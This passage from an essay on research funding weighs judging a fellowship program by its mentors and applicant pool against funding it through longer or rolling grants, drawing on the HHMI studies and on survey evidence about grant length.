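Another view is that a funder should mostly ignore what recent fellows have produced, and ask who mentors them and how the program chose them. The funder can see both before the program starts, and neither depends on a paper coming out in time. A program that keeps good mentors and a strong applicant pool will probably produce about as many leads as before. In the invented program, the 2025 cohort's bad year might have been only luck, and it would not have distracted a funder who looked at the program's mentors.

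This view is persuasive about mentors, because a funder can check what became of their earlier fellows and students. It is weaker about selection, because scores have been of little use to MATS in predicting how its fellows will do, and mentors' ratings did not visibly jump when the ninth program partly centralised review. According to the MATS selection website, the applicant pool limits the quality of a cohort more than the scoring method does. If so, a funder should pay more attention to who applies than to how elaborate the selection process is.

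A program can also do well on this test by admitting people who would have become leads anyway, so a funder who uses the test still needs to find out what became of the applicants the program narrowly rejected.

### The case for longer grants

The third position is to fund the program for several years and judge it once it has results, rather than every year. Its supporters usually cite a study of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder that supports outstanding biomedical scientists for long terms, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction.

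In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared 73 HHMI investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and worked on ordinary NIH grants. They adjusted the comparison group so that its record before the appointments resembled that of the HHMI group. After their appointments, the HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than the prize winners, and 96% more papers among the most cited 1%. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers with fewer citations than the scientist's own least-cited earlier work. They changed topics more, and their papers had newer keywords. This combination of more hits and more flops is what we would expect if longer, more forgiving support encouraged people to take risks.

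Nintil suggests the effect may be too good to be true. Before their appointments, the HHMI scientists already averaged 2.28 times as many papers in the top 1% as the comparison group. Adjusting for a gap that wide is hard, especially if HHMI's interviewers also saw qualities that don't appear in a publication record. By the end of their careers, the HHMI scientists had trained nearly five times as many early-career prize winners as the comparison group, which is the result closest to a fellowship's purpose. But that figure is unadjusted, and the best students may have gone to the most famous laboratories.

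HHMI also gives more money and freedom than the NIH, as well as more time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer funding. HHMI renews over 80% of investigators, so the median investigator has 16 years of support, and it gives two years of phase-out money to those it drops. The 2011 paper gave three years as the typical length of the NIH's grants, but Nintil found that fewer than 10% of these grants ran for three years or less.

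In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked a representative sample of US professors how a hypothetical grant would change their research, randomly varying its size and length to separate the two effects. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. Realistic changes in a grant's design (15% to 30%) shifted the share choosing any given strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points. In a second exercise, the average professor would give up only about $50,000 of a grant to have it for another year.

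These are answers to hypothetical questions, and salaried professors face different constraints from a small organisation that has to rent housing and sign mentors nine months ahead. Still, a fellowship with no other income is more like an untenured researcher than a tenured one. A three-year grant may make life much easier for the fellowship's staff without making them bolder. Nintil's *Fund People, not Projects V* finds little evidence about whether grants of one, two or ten years work best. Azoulay told MIT News that science as a whole might benefit from a division of labour between different kinds of grant.

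With longer grants, a funder would make renewal decisions less often but would still have to rely partly on early signs. At the end of a three-year grant to the invented program, the first cohort under the grant would be about two years out of the program. In the survival table, 2.7% of fellows are leads by then, about a quarter of the 11% who become leads within five years. At the end of a five-year grant, the first cohort would be four years out, and about 70% of its five-year leads would already be leads, but the later cohorts would still have few.

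A longer grant mainly protects a program from a single bad year, and a rolling grant would give much of that protection. The funder commits to two summers ahead and adds another each autumn, unless the early signs have been poor for two cohorts in a row. If it stops adding summers, the program has two years to find other money or close properly, much like HHMI's phase-out. For the invented program, the funder would then spend $6 million after losing confidence in it. Whether that is too much depends on how often the funder is wrong to lose confidence.
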